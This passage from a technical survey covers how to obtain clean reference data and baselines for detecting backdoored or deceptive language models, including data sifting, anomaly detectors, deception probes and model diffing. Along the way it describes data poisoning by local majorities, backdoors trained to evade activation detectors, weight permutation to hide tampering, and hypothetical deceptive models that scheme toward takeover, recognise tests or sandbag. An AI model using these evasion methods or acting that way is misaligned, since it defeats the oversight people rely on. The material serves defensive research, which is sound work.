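Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in every run for all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It did the same on collections of traffic signs and faces and on three subsets of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. It still succeeded on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had poisoned 40% of the attacked categories. Training five sifters on CIFAR-10 took about 500 seconds, while three of the five outlier methods first needed a fully trained model, which took an hour and a half to train.

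Defences applied after the sifting worked about as well with the sifted images as with images known to be clean. A tool for recognising backdoored models reached an AUROC of 0.995 with the sifted set and 0.992 with the clean one. With the sifted images, two methods for removing a backdoor cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 16% and 11%, slightly better than the 19% and 13% they achieved with clean images. All three defences did much worse with images drawn at random from the contaminated data.

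Zeng and colleagues suspect that sifted images work so well because they are unusually consistent examples of their categories. This consistency could be a drawback for the team, whose reference set also has to cover unusual but harmless requests.

The method also becomes unreliable when used to select too large a subset. On traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had swapped labels, but only about 2,000, or 5% of the dataset, when the attacker had subtly altered the images. Even 5% is more than the team needs.

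Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by adding noise to the poisoned images. The noise worked against the sifters they had already trained, but sifters trained on the altered data again selected 1,000 clean images. One of the three tests is less convincing because the noise also cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so an attacker would have no reason to use it.

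### What researchers have tried on language-model data

Meta-Sift (2023) was tested only on image classifiers. Later work uses two-level optimisation to select finetuning data for language models, but with a different aim. *SEAL* (2024) learns weights for the examples in a mixed dataset so that a model trained on them also does well on a separate safe dataset. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) does the same with clinician-validated safety data. Both start from the trusted set that the team is trying to obtain. *SAGE* (2026), a recent cleaning method for classifiers, also needs a few already verified examples.

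*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no trusted data. It calculates each example's gradient, which is how training on that example alone would change the model's last layer. It then compresses the gradients, sorts them into two groups by similarity, and discards the examples in the smaller group, on the assumption that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will poison only a small part of the data.

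They report that this finds nearly all the poisoned examples, but the ones it misses can matter. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on 3,401 questions and answers, a tenth of them poisoned. Against one attack, it missed 11% of the poisoned examples, so about 1.3% of the remaining data was still poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 examples from that data would include about 13 poisoned ones.

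GradSentry, their own method, doesn't compare examples with each other. An example's gradient is a large table of numbers, which can be broken down into separate directions of change, each with its own strength. For a clean example, a few directions usually account for most of the change. For a poisoned one the change is more spread out, perhaps because the example has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response. The method takes the 16 strongest directions, calculates each one's share *p* of their total strength, and computes

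score = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The scores for a whole dataset usually form two humps when plotted, and the method discards everything that scores above the low point between them.

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, whether the poison made up 1% of the data or 90%. Methods that sort examples into groups did badly once the poison exceeded half. GradSentry also discarded less from clean datasets, keeping 97% of the examples on average. Wu and colleagues' method, which always looks for two groups, discarded almost half of one clean dataset.

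GradSentry appears to work without a clean majority, but all four attacks used to test it taught the model the same response, an added invitation to click a malicious link. The tests therefore show that it can detect a fixed phrase attached to an otherwise normal answer, but not whether it would detect a subtly biased recommendation that is worded differently each time. In the main Phantom Transfer experiments, Draganov and colleagues took every example from the poisoned source, so there was no clean subset to find, and none of the eleven data-level defences they tried reliably removed the preference.

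Gradients pose another difficulty because the team needs a model to calculate them. Zhao and colleagues used models that had not yet learned the backdoor. If the team used a suspect model that already had the backdoor, the poisoned examples would teach it little that was new, and their gradients might look quite different. Meta-Sift largely avoids this problem by training its own small classifiers, but training a capable language model from scratch would be far too expensive for most teams.

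### Sorting data by what helps to predict what

Incompatibility clustering instead assumes that clean and poisoned examples don't help a model predict each other. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) define incompatibility using self-expansion error, which they measure for a set *S* by training a model on a random fraction of *S*, such as half, and counting its mistakes on all of *S*. They then mix in another set, *T*, train on the same fraction of the mixture, and count the mistakes on *S* again. If adding *T* doesn't reduce the errors, *T* is incompatible with *S*.

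They prove that if a dataset consists of two groups that are incompatible in this sense, as are all their subsets, then the smallest subset with the lowest self-expansion error comes entirely from one group. One could therefore find that subset, set it aside, and repeat until nothing is left. Finding it exactly would take far too long, so they train a model on a sample, keep the examples with the lowest loss, and repeat with a steadily smaller selection.

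The theorem guarantees that each subset is pure, meaning entirely clean or entirely poisoned, but doesn't establish which. To decide, Jin and colleagues train a model on each subset and have it vote for every subset on which it gets more than half of the examples right. Each vote is weighted by the number of examples the model was trained on, and a subset is kept if it receives more than half of the total weight. If most of the data is clean and the subsets are pure, the clean ones should win the vote.

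Jin and colleagues' defence reduced the attack's success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. It did so in 50 of 55 when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the targeted categories, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. This is weaker than Meta-Sift's perfect record, but the two results are hard to compare because Jin and colleagues tried to clean the whole dataset well enough to train on, which is much harder than selecting 1,000 safe images.

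The assumptions differ too. Meta-Sift requires only that a model trained on clean data does badly on the poison. Incompatibility also requires that training on poisoned examples doesn't help with clean ones. This is doubtful when the attacker leaves the labels correct, because an image of an aeroplane with a pattern over it can still help a model learn to recognise aeroplanes. In one such attack, Jin and colleagues found that more poison improved accuracy on the attacked category, and the groups remained incompatible only because accuracy on the other categories fell by more. The problem could be worse with text. In the attacks that Zhao and colleagues used, each poisoned example contains a correct answer followed by a bad link, so it probably helps a model answer clean questions.

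### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can find poisoned examples without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". Every altered picture was a correctly labelled cat in a hat, which could easily have been in the dataset anyway.

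An attacker may not need to change the training data, because unaltered data can already contain features that work just like planted triggers. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Text has many such features too. A model that answers in French whenever the prompt contains the words "in French" has learned a trigger and a response, and only someone who knows what users want can tell that this one is harmless.

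Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned examples form separate groups inside the model | An attacker designs poison that the model represents in much the same way as clean data |
| The trigger is small or has a known form | An attacker uses an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help with clean ones | An attacker leaves the labels correct |
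| A model can do well using only features that many clean examples share | Real datasets have important features that appear in only a few examples |

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes how the model handles other examples that contain it. The paper's justification is that any stronger feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own. In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the tenth of the data most associated with strong features (a fifth in one case) raised accuracy on images with the trigger from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%. But each experiment involved training 100,000 small models, which isn't feasible with large language models. In text, the strongest feature might also be something like "in French" rather than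 the trigger.

Sifting can still be useful despite this argument, because its assumptions may hold for the attacks people actually face. For most of the methods above, the crucial assumption is that most of the data is clean. When Zeng and colleagues raised the poisoned share to 50%, Meta-Sift no longer produced a clean set against any of the 12 attacks. It still did better than random choice, but about 12% to 32% of the data it selected from the attacked categories was poisoned.

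A sifter can keep the wrong part of the data. Suppose, for example, that 100 of the team's 100,000 examples answer the question of which software library to use for encrypting files. An attacker wrote 60 of them, all recommending library A, which has a security hole. The 40 honest ones recommend library B. A model trained on all 100 with equal weights would learn to answer A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded answer, would then be 0.51 on each poisoned example and 0.92 on each honest one.

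A weighting network like Meta-Sift's gives less weight to examples with a higher loss. If it gives each poisoned example a weight of 0.8 and each honest one 0.5, the 60 poisoned examples count for 48 and the 40 honest ones for 20. The model's probability for A, the library with the hole, then rises to 0.71. The loss falls to 0.35 on the poisoned examples and rises to 1.22 on the honest ones. Each further round widens the gap, and if the team then takes the 20 examples with the highest weights, all 20 recommend A.

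Incompatibility clustering would do no better, because even if it separated the two groups perfectly, the poisoned group would win the vote 60 to 40. Wu and colleagues' method would discard the clean group because it is smaller.

Now suppose that the 100 examples are the same, but library A is safe and the attacker wrote the 40 that recommend B. The sifter receives the same text and makes the same choice, which is now correct. No method that looks only at the text can choose correctly in both cases.

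Zeng and colleagues assume that most of the examples in each category are clean. They consider it impractical to poison a majority, and point out that for one well-known image model an attacker would have to control 200 million pairs of images and captions. But that figure is for the whole dataset, and a single category, or a narrow topic in a text collection, can be much smaller. The 60 bad examples above are a majority on their topic but only 0.06% of the collection. An attacker with 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a simple backdoor, could outnumber the clean documents on any topic that has fewer than 250 of them.

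The team can make it harder for an attacker to form a local majority by using information that isn't in the text. Before it runs a sifter, the team can limit how many examples it accepts from one account on any topic, if the platform records who contributed each one. The attacker would then need many accounts. For topics on which a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as encryption, the team could also ask someone who knows the subject which of the two libraries is safe.

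## Taking the baseline from the suspect model itself

Once the team has 1,000 prompts it believes are clean, it still has to establish what the model normally does with them. Most researchers run the suspect model on the prompts and record its answers or activations. This takes little compute, requires no second model, and describes the model the team wants to watch. But the recording is a sound baseline only if whatever is wrong with the model doesn't affect how it handles these prompts.

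### Measuring distance between activations

The simplest detectors measure how far a new prompt's activations lie from those of the reference prompts. The team chooses a layer and a position in the text, such as the last token of the prompt, and saves the activations there for all 1,000 prompts. It then calculates their average, *μ*, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones tend to vary together. If *h* is the list of activations on a new prompt, its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set is

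distance = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by how much variation is normal. Suppose two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. If a new prompt differs from the average by 10 in the first and 3 in the second, it is one standard deviation away in the first and six in the second, so its distance is √(1 + 36), or about 6.1. Nearly all of this distance comes from the smaller difference. If two activations usually rise together, a prompt on which one rises and the other falls also has a large distance, even if neither value is unusual on its own.

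A real model has far more activations. Llama 3.1 8B passes 4,096 of them from each layer to the next at every position, and 1,000 prompts are too few to show how 4,096 numbers vary together, so Σ has no inverse. Researchers either blend Σ with a simpler matrix or measure distance only along the directions in which the reference prompts vary most. The choice determines how much weight the detector gives to changes in directions where the reference prompts hardly vary. Such changes might come from a hidden behaviour or from a harmless request in Portuguese.

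### Tests on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this detector and many others on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They finetuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 Alice-like names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 Bob-like names. In addition problems, for example, the faulty rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The reference set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with unfamiliar names.

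The results varied widely between tasks and between models (figures are AUROC):

| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | quirk not learned | quirk not learned |
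| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | quirk not learned | quirk not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The "best" columns overstate how well the detectors would work for the team. The researchers knew which prompts were anomalous, so they could pick the best detector and layer after seeing the results. The team has no labelled anomalies and would have to choose in advance.

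Some of the failures had causes other than the detectors. On several tasks, Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. In the population questions, the correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even normal test prompts differed from the reference set. But neither cause explains the results on the sentiment task, where both models had learned the quirk and the average detector did about as well as guessing.

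Running more detectors of the same kind would not help much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of three activation-based detectors were strongly correlated (0.97 and 0.99). Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer were more independent, but Johnston and colleagues gained nothing by simply combining them with the activation-based ones.

A more encouraging result is that, on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, compared with 0.79 where it did not. Checking the outputs would have found nothing wrong with those right answers. The detector may, however, have been picking up the kind of name in the prompt rather than the faulty rule. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.95 when the only names were Alice and Bob, but when the names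 varied, the best detector that relied on the reference set alone averaged 0.87.

Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test prompts, because many prompts that follow the same faulty rule form a visible group. The best of these detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The team could do something similar by saving a week of users' prompts and analysing them together. It would then find repeated misbehaviour some days late, and would probably miss misbehaviour that occurs only once.

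### Nudging the weights instead

Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution uses losses rather than activations. It nudges the model's weights many times and checks whether the loss on a new prompt moves with the losses on trusted prompts. Each nudge combines a small adjustment that lowers the loss on a batch of clean samples, a pull back towards the original weights, and random noise. The language-model tests used 1,000 nudges and 313 trusted prompts.

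Suppose the loss on a trusted prompt over four nudges is 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. A new prompt with losses of 0.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.2 has a correlation of 1 with it, even though its losses are twice as large. A prompt with losses of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that it depends on different mechanisms. The method uses correlation because the loss on anomalous prompts tends to vary more widely, and these prompts would dominate a measure that was sensitive to the size of the variation.

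Keenan and colleagues compared the method with four activation-based detectors, which had access to the same clean data:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, Gemma 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, Llama 8B, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
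| Trigger is a user who works as a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, trained to hide from Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All the methods worked on a simple trigger that the model had learned thoroughly. They differed most when the model had to infer the user's job from a short biography, where Mahalanobis distance did only slightly better than guessing. In the last test, the researchers penalised the model during training whenever triggered prompts had unusual activations. They did not train it to evade functional attribution, so that method's perfect score doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who expected it.

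These tests were also easier than the quirky ones in that the trusted prompts and the clean test prompts came from the same collection. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly in quirky arithmetic, but that test used only those two names and questions of equal difficulty, and the version of the method used there analyses all the test prompts together. Activation-based detectors also already did well on this kind of task.

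The method is slow. On one high-end H100 processor, it took about 26 seconds per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a day's traffic of 10,000 prompts would take about 72 hours. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and using the slower method only on the prompts it flags. If it flagged 5% of the traffic, the second step would take less than four hours. But the faster detector would have to catch the prompts that trigger the backdoor, and on the software-engineer backdoor, Mahalanobis distance would have done little better than choosing prompts at random.

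### When clean prompts give a clean baseline

If a backdoor changes the model's behavior only when a trigger is present, prompts without the trigger give a clean baseline. The backdoor may still be active on those prompts, since a model that insults software engineers has to infer the user's job from every biography it processes. But this check gives the same result on every reference prompt, and removing it would not change the answers.

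A deceptively aligned model gives good answers because they serve its hidden aim, and the pursuit of that aim is what the team wants to detect. If the team recorded the model's activations on 1,000 harmless prompts as its baseline, the recordings would capture that pursuit and the team would label it normal.

This matters for functional attribution because Keenan and colleagues' explanation for its success may not apply to a deceptive model. They argue that an attacker who wants a backdoor to go unnoticed must leave ordinary answers unharmed, so the backdoor has to sit mostly in combinations of weights that those answers hardly depend on. They checked this in a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the clean images' gradients, but the backdoored images required 1,605. A deceptive aim that also produces the good answers need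 not be separated in this way. Slightly changing the weights that hold the aim could change the loss on good answers and on a betrayal together, which would make the betrayal look normal. Nobody has tested this on a naturally deceptive model, because researchers cannot readily obtain one.

### The dispute over deceptively aligned models

Paul Christiano, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, thinks a betrayal might still be detectable from what causes the model's answers to vary. Suppose each reference prompt asks whether a piece of code is safe. On every prompt, a deceptively aligned model works out whether the code is safe, considers lying, decides against it, and reports its belief. Its answers vary only because its beliefs about the code vary, since it decides to be honest every time. Then a user asks about code that would let the model escape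 supervision, and the model answers "safe" while believing the opposite. This answer results from a change in the decision to be honest, and that decision caused none of the variation in the reference set.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning may already help cause the good answers, so any explanation of those answers would include it. Christiano replied that one could replace the model's decision whether to deceive with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain every answer in the reference set. This reduced explanation predicts the answer "unsafe" for the new code, so it cannot explain an answer of "safe". He proposed flagging a new answer whenever some explanation accounts for almost all of the behaviour on the reference set but not for that answer.

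The remaining disagreement is about which explanation should define "normal". Two explanations fit all 1,000 reference answers in the example:

- The model reports what it believes about the code.
- The model gives whichever answer best serves its aim.

The lie breaks the first pattern but fits the second. Daniel Filan raised this problem in an interview with Mark Xu, a researcher at the Center, for the podcast AXRP. Filan imagined a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and that checks the date every day. The model is still following the same plan on day 50, so he doubted that its behaviour would count as a new mechanism. Xu answered that the explanation for the model's good behaviour must include the fact that the date check always gave the same result in training. On day 50 the result changes, which is enough to raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model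 will do next.

Christiano can accept that the second explanation is true, because his rule flags an input if even one good explanation fails for it. But this makes the rule very sensitive. If all the reference prompts date from before 2024, then "the year is before 2024" is also constant across the set, and Xu acknowledged that the method might flag everything the model does once the year changes. Any reference set has many harmless constants like this.

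Xu thinks such false alarms are tolerable as long as new inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the reference set. With a million reference examples, the model should do something it has never done before only about once in a million new inputs. By the same reasoning, the team's 1,000 prompts would give roughly one false alarm per 1,000 new prompts, or ten a day if the model handles 10,000 prompts daily. People could review those ten and add the harmless cases to the reference set. However, users' requests change over time, so new inputs may stop resembling the reference set. Filan and Xu discussed an AI that sees a meteor heading for Earth. It might do something unprecedented to deflect the meteor or to take advantage of the distraction, and a detector that reacts to novelty would flag both.

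Xu proposes comparing less of the model's reasoning with the baseline. In the vault example, the overseers would let the AI protect the diamond by any method, however new, and check only whether the diamond appears on the sensors for the usual reason. Suppose a camera and a scale each detect a diamond half the time in training. They do so at the same times, because a real diamond sets off both, whereas independent sensors would both detect one only a quarter of the time. Faults in the two sensors almost never coincide, so an explanation of the training data can assume that they never do. This explanation still holds if the AI builds a new kind of wall, because the diamond still sets off both sensors, but it fails if the AI tampers with each sensor separately.

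So the dispute depends partly on whether anyone can define which explanations count precisely enough to catch the lie without also catching every new situation. When Christiano wrote his post in 2022, the Center did not have an adequate definition of an explanation, and Xu told Filan that the approach would most likely produce nothing. The dispute also depends on whether the model's decision to behave well is constant across the reference set. If the model had already approved a few slightly flawed pieces of code when it expected nobody to notice, the decision would have varied, and an explanation that left it out would no longer fit. Xu admitted that it's complicated to know whether a clean set is clean when the AI may always be trying to make things look good. He suggested starting with the randomly initialised model, which is too incoherent to carry out a scheme, and checking whether later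 versions get good results for the same reason. The team can't do this because it has only the finished weights.

For now, Mahalanobis distance is a crude version of Christiano's test. If the decision to be honest shows up as a direction in the activations and never changes on the reference prompts, the activations will hardly vary in that direction, and the formula will give great weight to any change there. But it will give the same weight to changes in harmless features that were also constant on those prompts, so the team would face the false alarms that Filan and Xu discussed, with no principled way to reduce them.

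### Models that recognise a test

A baseline can also mislead if the model recognises the reference prompts as a test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked several Google models whether they would expect to see system prompts from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, in real use. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Every model except Gemma 3 judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Larger and newer models generally judged them least plausible.

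Because a yes-or-no question about whether a prompt is realistic may itself suggest a test, Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write each prompt. It often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This shows that the model can recognise a test when someone raises the subject, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

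If the suspect model behaves differently under test, a baseline built from artificial prompts will describe only that behaviour. Ordinary use would then look abnormal, and the team might respond to the false alarms by adding users' prompts to the reference set until the alarms stopped. Any misbehaviour in the model's responses to those prompts would become part of the baseline.

The team could reduce this risk by drawing its prompts from real use and having people check the answers. Prompts invented by hired writers are more likely to look like tests. The team could also ask the suspect model who probably wrote each of the 1,000 prompts, and replace those it attributes to researchers. This would catch the obvious cases, although a model concealing its suspicions could give a false answer.

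### Labelling honest and deceptive examples

The team could look for deception directly instead of looking for anything unusual. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A deception probe needs a reference set of answers known to be honest and another of answers known to be deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently put in either set.

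A model may give a false answer automatically, without intending to make the user believe anything. For example, if developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may learn only that response. To find out whether it also intends to make Alice believe something, they would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts to what she already suspects.

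The model may also be playing a role. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the White House prompt, it denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after it was told to stop role-playing. After a MASK prompt, the same instruction almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Its claim to be Qwen in the first case may therefore have been an honest mistake.

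Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can fairly safely label the answer deceptive. But if they label every other answer honest, the honest set will include any deception that the model did not write down. A probe trained on those labels might recognise only deception that the model spells out.

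Later studies still mostly create their labels by instructing the model to be honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) creates its training examples by telling a model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then giving it the same factual statement to make in either role. The lie-detection tests in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) use a training dataset in which the system prompt asks for either a truthful or a deceptive answer. Although labels like these make it easy to know whether an answer is false, it is hard to tell what the probe has learned to recognise.

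*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how badly this can fail when all the training examples are well behaved. If the instructions always call for the true answer, then "true" and "what the model was told to say" are the same label, and more data of this kind can't separate them. In a deceptive context with two possible answers, the labels become opposites, so a probe that has learned to track the instructions ranks the answers backwards. Probes trained only on compliant examples had an AUROC near 0 at the model's final layer. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples reached 1.0, so the model still contained the information about the truth. A team whose reference set contains only good behaviour has the same problem as the probes trained only on compliant examples.

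von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the same weakness in eight existing probes. They collected answers from models playing 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, along with correct answers from the same models as ordinary assistants. At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by noticing the character. They then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. A separate test pitted truth against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the probe had to prefer "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, to "[11]".

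These are the AUROC figures for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
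| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on that test is expected. Its success with the characters is better evidence that the extra examples help. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

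The team could use this method with its suspect model, but the method takes the model's ordinary answers as the standard of honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five such answers to each question and discarded the question if the answers did not match the facts. If a compromised model always lies about a topic, this check will remove the topic from the training data. If nobody can check the answers, the lies will be treated as honest. The team can therefore build a trustworthy probe only from questions it can already answer, and has to hope that the probe also works on other questions.

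## Using another model as the reference

A baseline recorded from the suspect model includes any fault that is active on the reference prompts. The team could instead run a second model on the same prompts and look into the differences, but then it needs a reason to trust the second model. It has three candidates:

- an earlier version of the same model, because it existed before the suspected tampering;
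- a much weaker model, because it seems unable to scheme;
- a model from an unrelated developer, because the same fault is unlikely to be in both.

### An earlier version of the same model

Model diffing means comparing two models, usually a base model and its finetuned version, to find out what changed between them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of web text. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the finetuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts. The average difference usually revealed what the finetuning was about, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

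Researchers have read the difference between the two models' activations in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that asks the model only to repeat words, and looked at which words the model predicted. They also added a scaled copy of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. A model finetuned on false facts about baking predicted "Culinary" in the first test and responded to a request for a joke with a cake-baking method in the second.

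Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the finetuning in 33 test models. The agent could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the test models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. The method worked about as well when they subtracted the original base model instead of the chat model they had finetuned. This would help the team, which can probably download a base model but not the last version before the tampering.

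The traces were so clear because the finetuning was narrow. If every example is about cakes, the model can predict them better with a slight, constant bias toward cakes, which persists when the text is about something else. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming just the topic. The broad finetuning that produces a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. Hiding a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset dilutes them in the same way, even if the attacker isn't trying to avoid leaving traces.

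A comparison can also find real changes but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Gemma model finetuned to assume that the user is a woman. Two diffing methods detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption.

Backdoors are even harder to detect if the attacker expects the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoored models and compared each with its base in several ways. Before they tried to hide the backdoors, the method from *Diff Mining* (2026) did as well as any other. It needs only the models' outputs, and lists the tokens whose scores the finetuning raised most often on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained each model to behave like its base whenever the trigger was absent. This largely hid the backdoors from comparisons of outputs and activations,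 but not from comparisons of weights.

An attacker can hide tampering from a comparison of weights by reordering the units inside a layer, along with the weights that connect to them. The model still gives the same answers, but subtracting the base model's weights now gives large differences everywhere. None of the tested methods resisted both tricks. Even the best results depended on knowing which word to look for in the ranked lists, and an auditor would have to notice that word unprompted.

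All these methods fail if the fault was already in the base model. Suppose that three activations stand for a friendly tone, a refusal and a hidden behaviour, and that the team measures them on the same prompt:

| | Friendly tone | Refusal | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tampered with the finetuning** | | | |
| Finetuned model | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Base model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 4 |
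| **Attacker poisoned the pretraining** | | | |
| Finetuned model | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Base model | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The finetuned model is identical in both cases, but in the second case the hidden behaviour cancels out. If honest finetuning had weakened that behaviour from 4 to 3.5, the difference would be −0.5, which is easy to overlook beside changes of 3 and 2.

The team could go further back, to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining. This would rule out more kinds of tampering, but the team would then have to find the fault among everything the model learned afterwards. Developers are better placed because they can keep many checkpoints and look for when a trait appeared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) mentions that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests over the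 course of training.

### A model too weak to scheme

A deceptively aligned model has to understand its situation well enough to recognise when good behaviour would serve its goals. If a model clearly lacks that ability, the team can use it as a reference without knowing anything about its goals.

Google tests its models for situational awareness, the ability to use information about oneself and one's circumstances (such as whether a conversation is a test), and stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. If so, showing that a model lacks either one is enough to rule out such harm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of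 4 stealth challenges.

Researchers disagree about how much such results prove. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining Google's version of the same argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly at these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. The situational awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and Google had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

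The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty program sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone hiding anything.

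That objection matters less for a reference model, which has no access to important systems and only supplies answers or probabilities for comparison. To mislead the team deliberately, it would have to work out what the team was using it for, recognise the suspect's harmful answers, and make them look normal. Sandbagging is also less of a concern in a very weak model, because failing a test on purpose requires some of the awareness that the test is meant to measure. The argument from inability is therefore more convincing for a small reference model than for the large models Google applies it to.

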